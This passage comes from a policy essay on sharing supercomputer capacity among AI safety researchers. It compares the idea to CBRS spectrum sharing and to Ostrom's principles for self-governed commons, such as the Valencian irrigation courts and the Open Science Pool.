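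### A standing entitlement for every verified researcher

The compute equivalent of an unlicensed band is a small number of GPU hours that every verified researcher can use without describing a project. An allocating body would check each researcher's identity and employer once a year, and the computing system would enforce the limits automatically, without panel review. The smallest ACCESS tier is close to this but still requires an abstract, and the spare capacity on Canada's platform is closer.

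Suppose 5,000 researchers each get 50 GPU hours a month on a machine like Isambard-AI:

5,000 × 50 × 12 = 3 million GPU hours a year, or about 6% of the machine's yearly maximum.

Fifty chip-hours would let a researcher run two chips for 25 hours. That is enough for a first interpretability experiment on a model with 70 billion weights, but not for training a sizeable model.

Three million hours a year is equivalent to about 342 chips running all the time. If an important open model came out and 500 researchers each started a 25-hour job on two chips the same evening, they would need 25,000 GPU hours, and the last of them would finish about three days later:

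25,000 GPU hours ÷ 342 chips ≈ 73 hours.

Most allocating bodies would take longer than that just to answer a request. As with Wi-Fi, heavy use slows service for everyone, but nobody is refused access.

The limit on chips per person raises the same problem as the power limits in CBRS. With a limit of four chips, nobody could study the largest open models, however long they waited. It would be better to limit each person's total chip-hours, so that a researcher could use twelve chips for four hours. Fewer people could then run jobs at the same moment, but each job would finish sooner.

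The body has to verify identities well, because at £2 per GPU hour each account is worth £1,200 a year, and someone with 50 false identities could take £60,000 of compute annually. Limiting each person to one account, confirmed by their employer, would stop most of this, but it would again exclude independent researchers unless the body accepted other proof of identity.

### Three classes on one machine

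CBRS suggests a way to share the rest of the machine:

| | CBRS | Shared supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Can displace everyone | Naval radar and other incumbents | The owner's urgent work |
| Can displace only general users | Priority licences | Guaranteed awards |
| Uses what is left | General access | Idle chips, open to every verified researcher |

AIRR already has something like the top two rows, because the government can pause ordinary projects for urgent national needs. Opening the idle chips to every verified researcher would add the third row.

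Suppose a researcher asks for eight chips for six hours, at six on a Friday evening, to test whether an open model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. Her job saves each answer as it runs. The scheduler confirms that her account is valid and finds that 5,400 of the machine's 5,448 chips are busy or needed for guaranteed jobs about to start. It gives her eight of the other 48, and her job begins in about a minute.

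At nine, the owner needs 48 chips for an urgent test. The scheduler gives every job on idle capacity five minutes to save its work and stop. The test ends at half past eleven, and her job resumes where it left off. It finishes at half past two in the morning, eight and a half hours after she asked. She has used 48 GPU hours without anyone reviewing her idea or any award holder having to wait for her.

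She would have had no claim against anyone if the urgent test had lasted all weekend. That is acceptable for a first experiment, but a team with ten days to test a model before its release needs a guaranteed award.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Certification works for radios because the harm they can do to other users depends mostly on things a laboratory can measure, such as power and frequency. It applies to each model rather than each installation. By WInnForum's count, CBRS has more than 350 approved models for about 432,500 base stations, so each approval covers at most about 1,200 stations on average. The FCC also controls who does the testing. In October 2026 it decided to stop recognising laboratories in countries without a reciprocal agreement with the United States, according to National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026).

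A chip has no comparable certificate, because the same GPU can run a study of deception, mine cryptocurrency or train a model to write malicious software. The scheduler records how many hours a job uses but not what the job is for. The nearest equivalent would be a standard software environment that the operator approves once, with a list of open models and no outside network connection. Researchers could start work in it immediately and would need a separate check only for something it didn't allow. The environment would prevent a model from attacking other people's computers, but not a researcher from doing irrelevant work. Random audits would be enough for an allowance of 50 hours a month, since a dishonest user could waste at most £100 of compute.

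Adding users is also harder with compute than with Wi-Fi. A new router in Kansas doesn't slow anyone down in Chicago, but every new user of a supercomputer joins the same queue. If the number of verified researchers doubled to 10,000, the allocating body would have to double the share of the machine it set aside or halve each entitlement to 25 hours. It should therefore publish the total share in advance and let the individual amount change each year.

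Idle capacity is also likely to vanish when researchers most want it. Suppose the machine is normally 80% full, which leaves about 1,090 chips idle. When an important model comes out, award holders want to study it too, and the machine becomes 97% full, leaving about 163. If twice as many people are now competing for idle chips, each gets:

(163 ÷ 1,090) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.5% of the usual amount.

To remedy this, an allocating body could follow the CBRS limit on priority channels and keep 2% of the chips, or 109 of them, out of guaranteed awards. That would take up about 955,000 GPU hours a year, the equivalent of 95 entry-level AIRR awards. This is a real sacrifice, but it would give people without awards some capacity during a rush, unless the owner needed the whole machine.

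CBRS can fail during an emergency. If a coastal sensor stops working, the access system must act as if a radar is present and clear the channel. As a hurricane approached Hawaii in September 2026, a power cut could have shut down about 500 base stations when people needed them for emergency information. Federated Wireless asked the FCC to suspend the rule, and the agency agreed the same day, with conditions. The FCC's approval, *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio* (2026), lists five similar waivers from earlier that year.

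An automated compute scheme would likewise need an official who can overrule it within hours. If the scheduler lost contact with the owner's system, jobs on idle chips could keep running until a person confirmed that the owner needed the chips. This default could be more lenient than the one for radio because delaying the owner's job by a few minutes is seldom as serious as jamming a naval radar.

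Neither design suits most evaluation capacity. An expert can't stop a test of biological risks at five minutes' notice and simply resume it that night. Access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off still needs case-by-case vetting.

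## Rules made and enforced by the users of a commons

In CBRS, officials write the rules and software enforces them. Villagers who share a pasture or an irrigation canal have often made and enforced the rules themselves, in some places for centuries. If researchers could do the same on a shared cluster, many decisions would not need an official.

### Whether a cluster is a commons

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A fishing ground is an example, because the sea is hard to fence off and two boats can't catch the same fish. A shared compute cluster meets only the second condition. A chip running one team's job can't run another's at the same time, but the operator can deny anyone access.

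Control becomes harder once people have accounts, because the operator can't easily tell when a team asks for more time than it needs. Excess requests lengthen everyone's wait but do little harm to the team that makes them.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued that incentives like this ruin shared resources. He imagined a pasture open to all. If 20 herders use it, and an extra cow earns its owner £100 a year but costs each herder £10 in poorer grazing, the owner gains £90 and the village as a whole loses £100. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin saw two ways out: private ownership or state control.

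In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin with cases where users had managed pastures, forests, irrigation canals and fisheries without state control or private ownership. The long-lived systems she chose had lasted from just over 100 years to more than 1,000. Unlike Hardin's herders, who act alone, the villagers she described met, agreed on limits and watched for people who broke them. She also described communities that failed, so her claim was only that users can sometimes govern a commons.

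### An irrigation rota in Valencia

Around the Spanish city of Valencia, small farms share the water of the Turia river, whose flow varies greatly from year to year. In a dry season, a farmer could save his whole crop by stealing water. In 1435, 84 farmers on two of the canals met in a monastery to write down who had rights to water, how they would share it and what fines they would charge.

When water is moderately short, as it usually is, the farms along a channel take turns in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much water as his crops need, with no time limit, provided he doesn't waste any. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, farmers with the neediest crops go first, and the canal's elected head, the syndic, may limit how long each gate stays open. The farmers have agreed on this change in advance, so they don't have to argue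 about principles during a drought.

A farmer who thinks his neighbour has taken water out of turn can go to the water court, which meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals serve as judges, but the syndic of the canal where the dispute arose steps aside. There are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the parties in public, and the judges decide immediately under that canal's rules.

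Fine books survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which farmers themselves started about a third and guards the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, and that the books record about 200 thefts a year:

200 ÷ (1,000 × 25) = 0.8%.

The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times higher, farmers stole on only about 3% of the occasions when they could have.

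The system is quick because the judges have little to decide. On Thursdays they rule on whether a farmer opened his gate too early, and they don't have to decide whether his crops deserve water more than his neighbour's. The FCC's hearings tried to make that kind of judgment about merit and took two years.

Researchers could use a rota to share blocks of chips too large to get through the ordinary queue. Suppose 12 teams sometimes need 500 chips at once, and each may hold them for up to two days. A team that isn't ready loses its turn, and two teams can swap. A team would wait at most 22 days between turns, and nobody would have to write a proposal. In the irrigation system of Murcia, Spain, each farmer has a fixed time slot, so he knows when his water will come but not how much. A cluster has the same number of chips every hour, so a team with a fixed slot would know both when its turn will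 come and how many chips it will get.

Historians have questioned Ostrom's account of these canals. Samuel Garrido pointed out in 2011 that she relied on works that present the Spanish irrigation communities as democratic. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, compared her account with research published since the 1980s and argued that her account needs updating. If powerful farmers dominated some canals, the rota would be weaker evidence that users decide fairly, though still good evidence that they can decide quickly.

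### The eight principles

Ostrom drew eight design principles, which she called speculative, from the long-lived commons she studied. Four of them describe the setting in which users govern themselves. Two of the examples come from Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps.

| Principle | Example | Counterpart in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | From 1483, an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the shared pasture | A published list of who is eligible and how many hours there are |
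| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in line with contributions | A Törbel villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed in winter | Separate job limits for each machine, and more hours for universities that contribute chips |
| Freedom to organise | Fishers can enforce their own rules if officials don't overturn them | A ministry that lets users change queue rules without its approval |
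| Several layers of organisation | Each Valencian canal has its own rules, and the syndics decide together when to begin low-water procedures | Each field divides its own share, and a joint committee settles conflicts between fields |

The other principles are local rule-making, monitoring, graduated sanctions and cheap settlement of disputes. These do most to replace official review.

**Local rule-making** means that most people who have to follow a rule can help change it. In Valencia, farmers elect their syndic every two or three years, and he must farm land on the canal himself. Users of a cluster could likewise vote on the maximum job length or on when a team must give back unused hours. One vote can replace hundreds of separate decisions. If users agreed that no team may run more than 100 chips during the two weeks after an important open model comes out, officials would not need to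 rank requests in that period.

Rules that users make aren't always efficient. Nine irrigation associations in the Philippines could have grown more food by sending more water downstream, according to a study that Ostrom cites. But each association's share of the water roughly matched the labour and materials it contributed, and farmers in a survey didn't complain that the division was unfair. Members worked about 39 days a year without pay and missed only about two. If an outside expert had redivided the water to grow more food, members might have done less of this work.

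**Monitoring** takes little effort when the person most harmed by cheating is already nearby. A Valencian farmer waits by his gate for his turn, so he can see whether the man before him takes too long. A cluster's operator could publish a page showing how many chips each team holds and how busy those chips are. A team waiting for 50 chips would soon notice that another had left 50 idle since Monday. Unlike review by fellow applicants, this doesn't require anyone to read proposals.

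**Graduated sanctions** start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. In Castellón the fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once. Ostrom argues that heavily fining someone who usually keeps the rules but breaks one in desperation causes resentment. On a shared cluster, a team that breaks a rule might first get a message, then go to the back of the queue for a week, then have its account suspended.

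Small penalties seem to conflict with the case for heavy ones after random audits. If a team cares only about its own gain, a penalty deters it when:

penalty > gain from cheating ÷ chance of detection

To deter rule-breaking, a penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain if the chance of detection is 5%, but only more than 1.25 times the gain if the chance is 80%. Users who watch each other closely can therefore use much lighter penalties than an auditor who checks one team in 20.

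But a few pennies were worth far less than the stolen water, so fear of fines can't explain why Castellón's farmers obeyed the rules so well. Ostrom argues that people will keep a rule if they are confident that most others do. Each small fine showed the other farmers that the guards were catching cheats, and damaged the offender's reputation. Reputation probably matters less among strangers who share a cluster for three months.

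**Quick and simple settlement of disputes** is necessary because even honest people read rules differently. Murcia has 30 irrigation communities, and each month its water court draws five syndics and two inspectors by lot. Three users of a cluster, also chosen by lot, could serve on a panel that meets in a short weekly call. If one team accused another of splitting a project between two accounts to move up the queue, the panel could check the scheduler's records and decide that afternoon, whereas an appeal at ACCESS can take two weeks. The panel would be poorly suited to deciding whether a dangerous experiment should go ahead, because that decision needs people with security clearance.

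### How well the principles predict success

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) scored 91 studies on how well they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

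They also coded 77 individual cases, noting whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three principles in two. Their counts give these success rates:

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
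| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
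| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle is associated with success, and the association is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. It is weaker for graduated sanctions, which some critics argued are unnecessary in communities with strong social ties.

These figures don't prove that the principles cause success. A community that already gets on well may find it easier to hold meetings and settle disputes. Cause can also run the other way. In one study of 95 Indian forest schemes, villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Each row also covers a different set of cases, because many studies didn't mention every principle.

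Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments on the paper. They tried to limit bias by deferring to each study's conclusions when their own impressions differed. They accepted that the list of principles is incomplete, since trust, group size and nearby markets also matter, and they didn't test whether the principles work for large systems. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010), a journal editorial, describes community management as having many successes but seemingly as many failures.

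A cluster also recovers from overuse more quickly than the resources in these studies. Overgrazing can damage a pasture for years, but an overloaded cluster works as well as before once the queue clears. Its users can therefore try a rule for a month and drop it if it fails.

### Computing that users partly govern

The OSG Consortium, a group of laboratories, universities and scientific collaborations, runs the Open Science Pool. The pool joins capacity from many clusters, mostly American, into one virtual cluster. In 2021 it delivered more than 280 million hours of computing, and some individuals used more than 30 million hours without paying or applying for an allocation, according to ACCESS.

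Anyone doing research with an American academic, government or non-profit institution can register to use the OSPool. A researcher logs in through her institution and confirms her email address. Under OSG's *OSPool User Registration*, a staff member contacts her within one business day to arrange a short consultation, and activates her account afterward. She could start within the week if they meet two days after that contact. Nobody reviews the merit of her project, and the pool divides capacity by fair-share, according to OSG's *OSPool*.

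Almost everyone uses this direct route. White and colleagues found that over 16 months, ACCESS allocations accounted for only about 53,000 credits' worth of the hundreds of millions of core-hours of computing on the pool. The pool is built for large numbers of small, independent jobs. A safety researcher could use it to run a small model on thousands of prompts, but not to train a large one, and she would have no guarantee of getting capacity on a particular day.

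Users have only an indirect say in the rules. A council of representatives from member institutions elects the executive director, whose team draws up policies. The council seeks consensus and otherwise decides by simple majority, according to OSG. Its members include physics collaborations that use the pool heavily and laboratories that supply machines. But researchers can use the pool without belonging to a member institution, so many have no representative.

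OSG handles misuse quickly but less gently than Castellón did. Researchers submit jobs from servers called access points. Staff collect data on every job and may contact an access point's operators if its users are wasting capacity. The operators are responsible for their users' behaviour, much as a syndic is for his canal. OSG's acceptable use policy allows it to suspend a researcher without notice, report her to her institution or disconnect a whole access point. The policy doesn't set out milder penalties for a first offence or a way to appeal, though both would be easy to add.

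The National Research Platform, led from the University of California, San Diego, also depends on contributed machines. Universities attach their own servers, many with GPUs, to a single cluster that research groups elsewhere can use. The GPUs make it more relevant to AI work than a pool that runs mostly small jobs. Because the universities supply part of the resource, they have their own reasons to watch how others use it, a feature of Ostrom's villages that most public schemes lack.

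### Newcomers, conflicts of interest and public money

Existing users gain from keeping newcomers out, since each new team reduces their share. The rules of Törbel, a Swiss village with shared pastures, deliberately excluded outsiders. An allocating body, rather than existing users, should therefore decide who is eligible, using published conditions, and could reserve some hours for first-time users. The Open Science Pool already separates governance from admission, since its council chooses the leadership but doesn't vote on individual researchers.

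Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem in AI safety, a small field in which many teams share funders or have worked together. Suppose a cluster has 30 teams, and six of the other 29 have close links to a team accused of misuse. A panel of three drawn from those 29 would include at least one linked team about half the time:

1 − (23 × 22 × 21) ÷ (29 × 28 × 27) ≈ 52%.

The operator can remove the six before the draw and still have 23 to choose from, just as Valencia's court excludes the syndic of the canal in dispute. This works only if teams declare their links. In a specialty with five teams that all know each other, the judges would have to come from another field.

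Taxpayers also need someone outside the group to check how it uses their money, and this is compatible with self-government. The government can set the total hours and publish every award, and independent auditors can check a sample. Users can still decide the order of the queue and deal with minor offences. In Murcia, the mayor presides over the water court but votes only to break a tie. An official could chair a users' panel on the same terms.

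A few heavy users consume most of the computing on a machine like those in ACCESS. If votes were weighted by hours used, these users could write the rules for everyone. If each user had one vote, light users could ban the large jobs that some research requires. Users could avoid both outcomes by requiring separate majorities of heavy and light users.

The hardest objection to user-made rules is that many researchers won't stay long enough to care about them. The farmers Ostrom studied worked beside the same neighbours for decades and expected their children to inherit the land. A researcher with a three-month award has little reason to attend meetings or punish a cheat she will never meet again. User-made rules therefore suit clusters with long-standing members, such as universities that pool their machines. For short awards, the operator should write the rules, ask recent users what went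 wrong and keep the weekly panel for disputes.
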